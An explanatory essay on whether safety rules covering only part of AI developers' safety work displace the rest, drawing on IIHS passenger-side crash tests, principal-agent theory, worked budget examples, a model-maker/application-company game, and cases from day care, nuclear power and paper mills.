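# How competition shifts to the safety work that AI rules leave out

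## What is the problem with rules that cover only part of safety?

A safety rule rarely covers everything that makes a product safe. It requires certain tests or precautions of every company in the field and leaves the rest to each company's judgement. For example, a law on artificial intelligence (AI) might require developers to test new models for dangerous abilities but not to study why models misbehave. Since every competitor must run the required tests, none falls behind by running them. But a company that does safety work outside the rule can fall behind competitors that skip it. Companies in a hurry may cut this work, or may come to think that complying with the rule is enough. Car crash testing is a well-measured example of what can happen to the safety work a rule leaves out.

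### The small overlap crash test

The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, crashes new cars and grades them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it added the small overlap test, in which a car travelling at 40 mph hits a rigid barrier with only the outer quarter of its front, much as a car might clip a tree or a utility pole. Such a crash misses most of the structure that protects people in an ordinary frontal collision. IIHS ran the test on the driver's side only, because every car has a driver and many carry no front passenger. By mid-2016, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

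The institute's engineers then ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had good ratings on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have rated good. The Buick Encore, Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 would have rated acceptable, the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. In the RAV4, the crash pushed the structure 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side, and the door opened. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) traced most of the difference between the two sides to such intrusion.

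Only one of the seven SUVs earned a good rating on the passenger's side, but that slightly overstates how much carmakers neglected it. Three of the SUVs held up structurally about as well on both sides, and one of them, the Encore, missed a good rating only because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. The other four were clearly weaker on the passenger's side. Two of those four looked symmetrical with their bumper covers off, and IIHS thought their makers had probably used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side alone.

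Toyota said in a statement that it had improved the driver's side at once "rather than waiting to re-engineer both" (CBS News, *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers*). Mazda pointed out that the steering column and pedals make any car somewhat asymmetrical, which IIHS accepts as part of the explanation. IIHS also bears some responsibility. Its chief research officer, David Zuby, said it had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that brought improvements to more vehicles sooner.

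Even so, there is good reason to think the choice of test mattered. IIHS also ran its older moderate overlap test, which covers 40 percent of the car's width, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V. Both did about as well as on the driver's side. Many models are sold worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run that test on the opposite corner, whereas only IIHS ran the small overlap test. Meier (2016), in *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test*, suggested that this was another case of "working to the tests". Two cars are a small sample, but the RAV4's results are hard to explain otherwise.

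Ford's 2015 F-150 pickup truck offers a similar comparison within a single model. IIHS had scheduled only the best-selling version, the crew cab, for testing. Ford added parts to that version's front frame, and it earned a good rating. When IIHS decided to test the extended cab as well, it found that Ford had not added the parts there, and the truck rated marginal (IIHS, 2015). Ford reinforced the extended cab for the next model year, and it earned a good rating too (Consumer Reports, *Ford F-150 Tops Latest Pickup Truck Crash Tests*).

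Passenger protection in cars took longer to catch up. IIHS began rating the passenger's side in October 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its highest 2018 award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). They are only loosely comparable with the SUVs because they were newer and of a different class, but many had improved passenger airbags that seemed designed with the test in mind. Of seven more small SUVs, five earned good ratings, but none had a structure rated better than acceptable (FenderBender, 2018). By March 2023, virtually every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides, according to its *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

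The case is limited as evidence about law. IIHS issues ratings and cannot ban a car, so the makers were responding to publicity and awards. Also, nobody had measured the passenger's side before 2012, so although passengers clearly missed an improvement that drivers received, the tests provide no evidence that they lost protection they once had.

### Why a common minimum helps AI developers

Frontier developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law sets its own threshold for which developers it covers. California's SB 53, for example, uses a threshold of 10^26 computing operations to train a model, which Anthropic (2025) called an acceptable starting point when it endorsed the bill.

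Safety work at these companies takes money, staff, computing power and time from faster or more capable development. This is its safety cost, which researchers also call the alignment tax. Alignment is the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work and more than 100 others were to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

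How much such a delay hurts a developer depends on what its rivals do in those six weeks. Race pressure is the loss a developer expects from being slower than its rivals, and it discourages caution even at a company that believes caution is right. If all the rivals wait too, the delay still costs money, but no developer falls behind.

This is the main argument for a safety floor, a minimum level of safety work that a rule requires of every developer it applies to. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic argued that without the bill developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The bill's sponsor made a similar case in a California State Senate press release, presenting SB 53 as a way to turn voluntary commitments into a level playing field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) extended the argument from disclosure to speed, saying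 that if developers slowed down together, they could do more alignment work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

These arguments come from a company that the rules would bind and that may gain from them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but observed that Anthropic was winning that race and questioned whether the industry should police itself. A rule that slows every company equally also keeps the leader ahead. A minimum standard also doesn't remove pressure from rivals it doesn't cover, and President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for milder rules.

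Where it applies, a floor removes the advantage of skipping covered work, which is the safety work that a rule names and checks. Companies can still gain an advantage by skipping uncovered work, which reduces risk but isn't required by any rule. If we treat the IIHS rating as a rule, then for car makers between 2012 and 2017, protecting the driver's front corner was covered work and protecting the passenger's was uncovered.

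### Four effects that are easy to confuse

People who worry about partial rules often have different mechanisms in mind, and an example helps to separate them. Suppose a developer employs 100 people on safety, of whom 40 test models for dangerous abilities and 60 research ways to detect deception by a model. A new rule then sets a testing standard that takes 60 people to meet.

Displacement is a fall in uncovered work caused by a rule that raises covered work. For example, a developer required to do more testing might keep its safety staff at 100 but move 20 people from research to testing, which cuts research from 60 people to 40. The public could still be safer if the extra testing prevents more harm than the lost research would have. Showing displacement would require measuring uncovered work before and after the rule and comparing the change with the change at similar developers not subject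 to the rule. It would also help to know whether uncovered work fell most where the rule forced the largest increase in testing. A decline in research alone is not enough, because race pressure might have caused it anyway. The 2016 crash tests do not meet this standard because they have no starting measurement for the passenger's side.

In the ceiling effect, firms that would have done more of the covered work than the rule requires fall back to the minimum. If a second developer already had 80 people testing models when the law defined 60 as sufficient, its managers may see little reason to pay for the other 20. The sign of this effect is a cluster of firms at the legal standard, including some that used to exceed it. An industry average may hide the effect completely, because the rule also lifts the weakest firms, so average effort can rise at the same time. Amodei's proposals for federal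 law would leave firms liable for harm even when they comply, as InfoCom reported, which would give them at least one reason to do more than the rule requires.

Risk compensation can occur without any cut in safety work. A developer carries out the required tests, finds its models safer and then offsets part of that gain by taking more risk, perhaps by releasing them sooner or giving them access to more sensitive systems. The evidence would be riskier conduct after a real safety improvement, along with a smaller fall in harm than the improvement should have produced. Some familiar statistics cannot detect this. A 2023 IIHS study found that drivers of cars with a good small overlap rating were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor one. That figure measures deaths per crash, so it would not get worse if people in safer cars drove less carefully and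 crashed more often.

Another claim, about the market as a whole, is that when a rule makes rivals equal in one respect, they compete harder on whatever it leaves free. For AI developers this could mean shorter gaps between releases or more spending on capabilities. Either change would count as evidence only if it came after the rule took effect and went beyond the existing trend, preferably with a comparison group of developers outside the rule. This effect requires rivals, whereas displacement can happen in any organisation with a fixed budget, which may have to take staff from one task to do another.

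Fiercer rivalry does not always have to reduce safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy safety practices that no rule requires. For example, Anthropic asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei reports that those companies soon take more interest in that practice, though this is one executive's account of his own firm's influence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz likes the recruitment mechanism but doubts that the overall trade-off is worthwhile, because a company that leads on safety by staying at the frontier also spurs its rivals to build more powerful systems. He also considers Anthropic's own standard of safety badly inadequate.

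### The case that a floor raises other safety work

A floor could also increase the safety work it doesn't cover, rather than displace it. A developer that must test its models has to hire people who know how, build the tools they need and get managers used to hearing bad news before a release. Much of this is also useful for work the rule doesn't cover. The same team might look for other faults at little extra cost, whereas without the rule there might have been no team. If this is right, uncovered work should grow most at the developers that the rule forced to expand their covered work. Economists have formally set out the conditions that determine whether the two kinds of work support each other or compete for the same resources.

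The small overlap case gives this view some support. Three of the seven SUVs had similar structures on both sides before IIHS rated the passenger's side. One of them was the Tucson, the newest design in the group, whose previous version had earned a poor rating in the driver-side test. Toyota said it was building improvements into both sides of vehicles on its new platform, beginning with the 2016 Prius. So the one-sided fixes may have been partly a stopgap, with makers improving the other side when they next redesigned the whole car.

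The back seat is a less encouraging precedent. From 1995 the moderate overlap test used a single dummy, in the driver's seat, and cars improved until every model earned a good rating. Makers added airbags and better seat belts in the front but often did not fit them in the rear. Rear passengers had once been substantially less likely than people in front to die in this kind of crash. In cars from the 2007 model year onwards, belted rear passengers had a 46 percent higher risk of fatal injury than people in front, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022). IIHS attributes the change to progress in the front seats, so this too was a lag rather than displacement, but it was a long lag, and the technology was already in the same cars. When IIHS added a dummy in the second row, 27 years after the original test began, only two of 15 small SUVs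 earned a good rating and nine were rated poor. About 60 percent of 2025 models were rated acceptable or good, according to ConsumerAffairs' *IIHS Safety Tests and Awards*.

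## When does a rule on one kind of safety work reduce another?

A rule on one kind of safety work tends to reduce another kind when both need the same staff, money or attention, and to increase it when the required work makes the other kind cheaper or easier. The standard economic account of this is about employees rather than regulated companies, and was developed partly to explain why so many jobs pay a flat wage.

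### Rewarding one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and drill the basic skills that tests measure. Which side is right depends on how the two kinds of teaching affect each other.

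In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The teacher does some of the unmeasured work without extra pay because it is satisfying up to a point, and stops when another hour would be a burden. A bonus for test scores can lead the teacher to spend more time on basic skills. If this leaves the teacher more tired, the unmeasured work becomes a burden sooner and the teacher does less of it, which makes the two tasks substitutes. But if preparing lessons on basic skills also makes the other lessons easier to teach, the tasks are complements, and the bonus increases both.

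The model also shows when the bonus is worthwhile. Let d = C12/C22 be the amount of unmeasured work that the teacher drops for each extra hour of measured work. C12 is how much an extra hour of measured work adds to the burden of the next unmeasured hour, and C22 is how much an extra hour of unmeasured work adds to it. Let B1 and B2 be the value to the school of one more hour of measured and unmeasured work. The best bonus is then B1 − d × B2, divided by a positive number that grows with the noise in the test and the teacher's dislike of risk. If d is 0.5, the school should offer a bonus only if a measured hour is worth more than half as much as an unmeasured one. If the tasks are complements, d is negative, so the bonus also increases unmeasured work, a benefit that the test scores don't measure.

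The result is starkest when the worker finds the two tasks equally tiring and doesn't care how the hours are divided. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a builder remodelling a house. The client can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful. For a flat fee, the builder will put in a reasonable number of hours and divide them as the client asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the builder than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends all the hours on speed. Since a careless job is worthless to the client, the client does best to offer no bonus.

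Some real contracts fit this pattern. Home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. In the model, this difference arises because a restaurant's long-term value is hard to measure, and a manager chasing a sales bonus might neglect it. These examples are suggestive but do not test the theory. Remodelling contracts might also lack deadlines because clients keep changing the design, which Holmstrom and Milgrom consider plausible.

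A safety floor resembles the teacher's bonus, with covered work as the measured task and uncovered work as the unmeasured one. The comparison between B1 and d × B2 also applies, so a floor that displaces some uncovered work still helps if the covered work it adds is worth more than the work it displaces. However, a bonus rewards every extra hour on the measured task, whereas a floor gives the developer no further reward for covered work once it complies.

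Holmstrom and Milgrom identify two ways to encourage a task. An employer can reward it directly or reduce what the worker gains from competing tasks. The second way works even when nobody can measure the task. For AI developers, the main competing task is going faster, so anything that makes speed less profitable should encourage safety work that the rules leave out, even if no regulator can observe it.

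They also find that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. An AI developer could follow this advice by keeping its researchers out of compliance testing. Testing would then not draw the researchers' attention away from their research, but the company could still shrink the research group to pay for more testers.

### Five developers with a fixed budget

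The teacher in this model has no rivals, but race pressure is central to the worry about AI, so the invented example below adds it. Its formulas don't come from a published model, and its numbers are not estimates of anything at real companies.

Suppose five equal developers each have a budget of 1, which they divide between speed (x), covered safety work (a) and uncovered safety work (b). Each developer chooses the split that maximises

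(its share of the five developers' total speed) × x^0.2 × (ab)^0.2.

The developer's share of total speed represents its share of the market. The term x^0.2 means faster development also makes the market somewhat more valuable. The last term, (ab)^0.2, is the chance that the developer avoids a disaster that would wipe out its earnings. Because this term multiplies a by b, each kind of safety work is useless without the other.

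The developer's best split depends on how much a 1 percent increase in each activity adds to its payoff. A 1 percent increase in speed adds about 0.8 percent through market share, rather than a full 1 percent, because the developer's own speed is a fifth of the total against which its share is measured. It adds another 0.2 percent by making the market more valuable, for a total of 1 percent. A 1 percent increase in either kind of safety work adds only 0.2 percent. The developer therefore divides its budget in the proportions 1 to 0.2 to 0.2, which gives x = 0.714 and a = b = 0.143. With this split, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.46.

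Now suppose a rule requires a to be at least 0.3. Each developer does only the minimum and divides the remaining 0.7 between speed and uncovered work in the same proportions as before, so x = 0.583 and b = 0.117. Uncovered work has fallen by 18 percent, which is displacement. But the chance of avoiding disaster has risen to 0.51, because the gain in covered work outweighs the loss in uncovered work.

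In this example, the floor reduces uncovered work only because it leaves developers less money for everything else, not because it makes rivalry fiercer. Speed and uncovered work each lose 18 percent of their spending, so each developer still spends five times as much on speed as on uncovered work. Of the extra 0.157 that each developer spends on covered work, 0.131 comes from speed and 0.026 from uncovered work.

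The developers also gain. Each still has a fifth of the market, and the lower risk of disaster is worth more to it than the lost speed, so its expected payoff rises by about 7 percent. No developer would have made the change alone, because it would have lost market share to the other four. Anthropic and the sponsor of California's SB 53 made this level-playing-field argument, and it holds here even though the rule displaces some other safety work.

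Displacement still removes a little under a third of the improvement that the rule could have produced. If the developers had given up only speed to do the extra covered work, and left b at 0.143, the chance of avoiding disaster would have risen to 0.53 instead of 0.51.

A much stricter floor would do more damage. The chance of avoiding disaster peaks at 0.53, when the floor on a is 0.5. Above that, the extra covered work is worth less than the uncovered work it displaces. Floors above 6/7, or about 0.857, leave safety lower than it would be with no rule. With a floor of 0.9, uncovered work falls to 0.017 and the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 0.43. It is hard to imagine a law that made a developer spend six-sevenths of its entire budget on covered work, so on these assumptions displacement is a reason to expect less from a rule but not to oppose it.

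### When developers treat all safety work alike

That conclusion depends on the example's assumption that the developer earns more when its real chance of avoiding disaster rises, which gives it a reason to keep both kinds of work going. In practice, some of the benefit of safety work comes from customers, investors and officials who like to see a company take safety seriously, and who may not be able to tell one kind of safety work from another.

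We can represent this by replacing (ab)^0.2 in the developer's objective with (a+b)^0.4. The developer now benefits from its total safety work however it is split, but the real chance of avoiding disaster is still (ab)^0.2. Without a rule, the developer again spends 0.714 on speed and 0.286 on safety work in total. We assume it divides the safety work evenly, so a and b are both 0.143, as before.

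The same floor of 0.3 now exceeds the 0.286 of safety work that the developer wanted to do in total. The developer has no reason to do any uncovered work, so b falls to zero, and speed falls only from 0.714 to 0.7. The drop in uncovered work offsets more than 90 percent of the increase in covered work. Every developer complies with the rule and does slightly more safety work than before, but the real chance of avoiding disaster is zero.

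Even a milder floor does harm here. Suppose the rule requires only 0.2 of covered work and the developer does exactly that much. With its total still at 0.286, its uncovered work drops to 0.086, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 0.46 to 0.44. In the original version of the example, the same floor would have raised that chance to 0.48.

The fall to zero occurs only because the formula makes covered work useless on its own. If covered work gave some protection by itself, the loss would be smaller and could even become a gain. The harm depends on the mismatch between what benefits the developer and what reduces the risk. It is serious when the developer treats the two kinds of work as substitutes but reducing the risk requires both. The same mismatch arises with the builder, who is equally willing to spend an hour on speed or on care, while the client needs both.

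Without that mismatch, there is much less to worry about. If two kinds of work do the same job, such as two tests for the same fault, it hardly matters that a rule shifts effort from one to the other. And if the developer knows that it needs both kinds and stands to lose from a disaster, it will protect the uncovered work out of self-interest, as in the original example. So to judge a rule, it helps to know whether the work it leaves out does something the required work can't, and whether dropping that work would hurt the developer.

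### What extra money or shared tools would change

In both versions of the example, the developer has a fixed budget, but real developers can raise more money, and a government could pay for the work it requires. Suppose each developer receives an extra 0.157, the amount that the floor of 0.3 adds to its spending on covered work. In the original version, the developer then returns to its old levels of speed and uncovered work, so the displacement disappears, but five-sixths of the extra money goes to speed.

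That would be a concern if faster development were itself dangerous, a possibility the example ignores. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). In the model, more resources per firm always bring the technology sooner but can either raise or lower the risk of catastrophe.

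If the developer values only its total safety work, the extra money helps much less. Most of it still goes to speed, and uncovered work recovers to only 0.031, about a fifth of its original level. The chance of avoiding disaster is 0.39, lower than with no rule.

Shared tools work differently, because they make uncovered work cheaper. If complying with the floor cuts the cost of uncovered work by 20 percent, each developer in the original version still spends 0.117 on it, but that money now buys 0.146 units, slightly more than before the rule. In this example, a saving of a little over 18 percent is enough to cancel the displacement. This is a simple version of the argument that the two kinds of work are complements.

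| Situation | Uncovered work, if the developer values both kinds | Chance of avoiding disaster | Uncovered work, if it values only the total | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.143 | 0.46 | 0.143 | 0.46 |
| Floor of 0.3 | 0.117 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.3 and extra money of 0.157 | 0.143 | 0.53 | 0.031 | 0.39 |
| Floor of 0.3 and uncovered work 20 percent cheaper | 0.146 | 0.53 | 0.036 | 0.40 |

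Money and tools can therefore make up for a tight budget but, on this scale, not for a developer that sees no difference between the two kinds of work.

### When the cut happens at another company

Displacement can also happen between companies. For many AI products, a model maker trains a general-purpose model and an application company adapts it for a particular use. Benjamin Laufer's article for Fast Company Middle East gives the example of a company that builds an application for clinical notes. A rule that covers only the application company leaves the model maker's safety work uncovered.

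*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this relationship as a game. In its simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The model maker raises it first, and the application company can then raise it further. Each company's cost is the square of the amount it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. The product's revenue equals its final level of safety, and in the case described here the companies split the revenue equally.

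Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, because an extra unit earns it half a unit of revenue and would cost more than that beyond 0.25. The final level of safety is 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875 (revenue of 0.25 less a cost of 0.0625).

Now suppose a rule requires the application company to bring the finished product up to 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 it already reaches. The model maker can now add nothing and leave the application company to reach 0.49 by itself. The application company then spends 0.2401 of its 0.245 revenue, so it makes almost no profit but stays in business. The model maker spends nothing and makes a profit of 0.245, up from 0.1875 before the rule. The product ends up slightly less safe than without the rule.

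The same thing happens for any floor between 0.375 and 0.5. The model maker earns half of the floor if it adds nothing, which exceeds 0.1875 when the floor is above 0.375. Final safety then drops to the floor. Safety falls most when the floor is near the bottom of this range. With a floor of 0.38, the application company adds 0.13 more than before, which viewed alone would suggest that the rule had worked. But the model maker adds 0.25 less, so safety falls from 0.5 to 0.38.

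Floors below 0.375 have no effect. Floors above 0.5 raise safety, but the application company still bears most of the burden. With a floor of 0.6, the model maker adds only about 0.05, just enough to keep its partner from giving up.

These numbers depend on the equal split of revenue. The range of harmful floors shrinks when the application company keeps more of the revenue, because the model maker then gains less from free riding. If the model maker received only a fifth, the range would run from 0.45 to 0.5. But Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak floor backfires whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. Letting the companies negotiate the split doesn't reliably prevent this. The full model adds a second product feature, performance. In a later version of the paper, they prove that some weak floor backfires there too, whenever the market already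 leads both companies to invest in both performance and safety.

That last condition matters because the model maker can cut its safety work only if it was already doing some. In this model, it does some because safer products earn more. If customers paid nothing for safety, neither company would invest in it without a rule, so even a weak floor would be an improvement. The model is therefore most relevant to risks that customers notice and care about, such as errors in clinical notes, and less relevant to risks that fall mainly on other people.

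The paper's other main result is that a rule can increase both safety and profits. Suppose the rule requires the model maker to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1. Each company then adds 0.5, which doubles safety compared with having no rule and raises each company's profit from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without the rule, both companies underinvest because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue. They could promise each other to do more, but once the model maker had done its part, the application company would earn more by breaking its promise. The rule makes the promise enforceable, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

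But the floor on the model maker only helps if it is high enough. If the rule required only 0.1 from the model maker and 0.45 from the finished product, the model maker would do just the required 0.1, and safety would fall to 0.45. A floor on the model maker alone never backfires in this model, because the application company can't undo the model maker's work.

That feature is one of several simplifications. In reality, adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards, as the later version of the paper acknowledges. The paper's mathematical model also measures all safety on one scale, so a unit of safety counts the same whether the application company or the model maker adds it. Some safety work is practical only while an AI model is in training, and an application company couldn't replace it. It is unclear which way this would change the result. Losing the model maker's work would be more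 serious, but a model maker that knew its partner couldn't make up the difference might be less willing to cut it. The paper has since appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to Laufer's article. Peer review gives some assurance about the mathematics, but not about how closely real companies resemble the ones in the paper.

The model also has only one model maker, which limits what it can show about race pressure. If there were several, an application company that had to meet a floor could choose the safest model, so a model maker that free rides on others' safety work would lose business. But the model makers might also compete on speed and neglect safety even more. Laufer and colleagues leave these questions to future work. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model rival firms in *AI Safety and Competition*, but they study when firms release their products rather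 than which safety work they do. They find that an advantage to moving first can lead firms to release too early, especially when their technologies are similar, and that firms sometimes wait too long because they hope to learn from their rivals' experiments.

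## Do firms stop at the legal minimum?

In the original version of the five-developer example, each developer already spent 0.143 of its budget on covered work, so a rule requiring 0.1 would have changed nothing. A firm with good reasons to do more than the law requires normally still has them after the law passes. The ceiling effect occurs only if the rule weakens one of those reasons.

Rules could lead firms to stop at the legal minimum in three main ways. First, a rule gives managers a stopping point they can defend. A manager who wants to end testing and release a product can point to the standard instead of arguing that the testing was enough, and whoever wants more testing has to justify the cost. Second, a rule can replace a sense of responsibility with a price to pay or a checklist to complete. Third, the law may shield a firm that complied from lawsuits, so doing more no longer saves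 it money.

### A fine for late parents

The best-known evidence that a rule can weaken a sense of responsibility comes from day care. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with the children when parents came late. The contract did not say what would happen to late parents. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, then had six randomly chosen centres fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving at least ten minutes late. These centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

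| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled where parents were fined for it and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data cannot rule out either. In the first, parents had limited their lateness because they didn't know how the centre would react if they were late too often, and it might even have expelled the child. The fine led them to believe that the worst they faced was 10 shekels, and they still believed this after it ended. In the second, parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they shouldn't exploit, but once it had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked.

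Either explanation could apply to a company. Before a law exists, a developer may worry about how officials and the public would react to careless work, and it could then infer from a modest legal standard that they will be satisfied with little. Or its staff may feel responsible for preventing harm until the law leads them to see safety as a list of tasks for the compliance department.

But it is a stretch to apply a study of parents to firms. The fine was small, about half what a babysitter earned in an hour, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Later surveys that described the same situation found the usual result, that a fine makes people less willing to be late, although survey answers are weaker evidence than what parents actually did. The experiment also tested a penalty for bad behaviour, whereas the ceiling effect concerns firms that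 were already doing better than the rule requires.

### Three Mile Island

An inquiry into the US nuclear industry found something closer to the ceiling effect. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and the core was badly damaged. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny.

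The Kemeny Commission (1979) concluded that regulations as voluminous and complex as those then in force could themselves harm safety. Utilities, their suppliers and the regulator put immense effort into making plants comply, and the commission wrote that in the process "the satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety."

For example, the plant's operator training met the standard of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its candidates scored above the national average in the NRC's licensing exams, but the training had not prepared them for this accident. The NRC's safety reviews had also concentrated on large, sudden pipe breaks, in which automatic equipment has to respond within moments. The industry had given much less attention to smaller leaks, which develop slowly and depend more on what the operators do.

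This was partly a ceiling effect, since managers took meeting the training standard as proof that the training was good enough. It also resembles displacement, because complying used up attention that people could have given to other dangers. The commission drew its conclusion from testimony and documents, without a comparison group of plants with fewer rules. Its findings are therefore good evidence of how people in the industry thought, but not of whether a utility with fewer rules would have trained its operators better. The commission still wanted a regulator, though a reformed one, as well as higher standards set by the industry, which soon founded a peer body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

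### What compliance is worth in court

A firm that complies with every rule may still harm someone. If the law treats compliance as a full defence, the injured person cannot win damages. If the law treats it only as evidence of care, the court may still decide that a careful firm would have done more.

The second approach is usual in the US. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs, says that a firm can comply with a regulation and still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken more precautions. But there are exceptions. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during a patient's heart procedure. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue the maker under state law for the device's design or labelling, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it through its strictest review.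 A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court upheld damages for a musician who lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label.

Whether compliance is a full defence or only evidence of care affects whether firms stop at the legal minimum, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer has met every legal requirement and knows of one more precaution, which costs $10 million and would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. The precaution is worth taking because it reduces the expected harm by $20 million. If compliance is a full defence, the developer owes no damages either way and saves $10 million by skipping the precaution. If compliance is only evidence, and a court would find the developer careless for skipping the precaution, skipping it means expected damages of $30 million, so the developer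 saves money by taking it.

Liability can be weak even without a full defence. If the same developer could pay only $200 million before going bankrupt, its expected damages would be just $6 million, and it would skip the precaution. It might also skip it if victims were unlikely to discover the omission or prove that it caused the harm. In these cases, a full defence would change little, because the threat of a lawsuit was not making the firm much safer.

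One reasonable argument for a full defence is that regulators often understand a technology better than juries do. Another is that firms may accept a stricter standard in exchange for certainty. But a full defence relies heavily on the standard being right. A firm usually knows more about its own product than the regulator did when writing the rule, and the defence gives the firm no reason to act on that knowledge.

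### Mills that pollute less than the law allows

Large pulp and paper mills in the US kept their water pollution well below legal limits between 1990 and 2004. If firms generally did only what the law required, we'd expect the mills to cluster just inside those limits. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, followed 251 mills in 28 states using monthly reports from that period, with a gap in 1997. The mills' permits limited two main water pollutants, organic waste (which uses up oxygen in the water as it decays) and suspended solids. On average, the mills discharged less than 40 percent of the organic waste and about 30 percent of the solids allowed. Only about 1 percent of mills broke a limit in an average month.

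Enforcement affected even mills that were well within the law. In the year after a state fined one mill, discharges at other mills in the state fell by about 6 percent for organic waste and 8 percent for solids. The data included only 39 such fines, averaging about $32,700, so each had an unusually wide effect. Worse polluters tended to respond more, but Shimshack and Ward found reductions at every level of pollution they examined. The highest levels were roughly 75 percent of permitted organic waste and 62 percent of permitted solids.

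Even mills that discharge half of what they are allowed react when another mill is fined. Shimshack and Ward's main explanation is that mills don't fully control what they discharge. They treat waste with microorganisms, which are sensitive to temperature and acidity, and many treatment basins are outdoors. About half of all violations for organic waste came from mills that typically discharged less than half of their limit. A mill therefore needs a margin for bad months, and a bigger one when fines seem more likely. Reducing organic waste and reducing solids are complements because the same treatment removes both, so a mill that worries about its organic waste cuts its solids too.

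This kind of overcompliance is largely a response to the law, and it depends on the type of rule. The mills had to keep a result that varied from month to month within a limit, so aiming exactly at the limit would have been reckless. But an AI developer required to run a particular test or publish a particular document knows whether it has done so, and needs no margin.

Fear of violations may not be the only reason mills discharge less than the law allows, and Shimshack and Ward do not try to explain why average discharges were so low to begin with. In *Social License and Environment Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) studied 14 mills in the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and conducted about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, activists and others. The mills emitted an average of 37 percent of the water pollution that their permits allowed. Rewards from customers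 do not explain this, since mills had found it hard to win business by selling greener products. The industry was also fiercely competitive and only sometimes profitable.

Managers often explained their efforts by citing a "social license", meaning acceptance by neighbours, campaigners and the wider public. Managers at one mill said they feared informal punishment by the public and the media more than legal penalties. Another manager wanted to be on good terms with local activists before any spill, because a spill would be much harder to handle otherwise. Many businesspeople also assumed that any harm they caused, even if legal now, would eventually bring public censure, regulation or lawsuits. A firm that expects this has little reason to do only what the law requires today.

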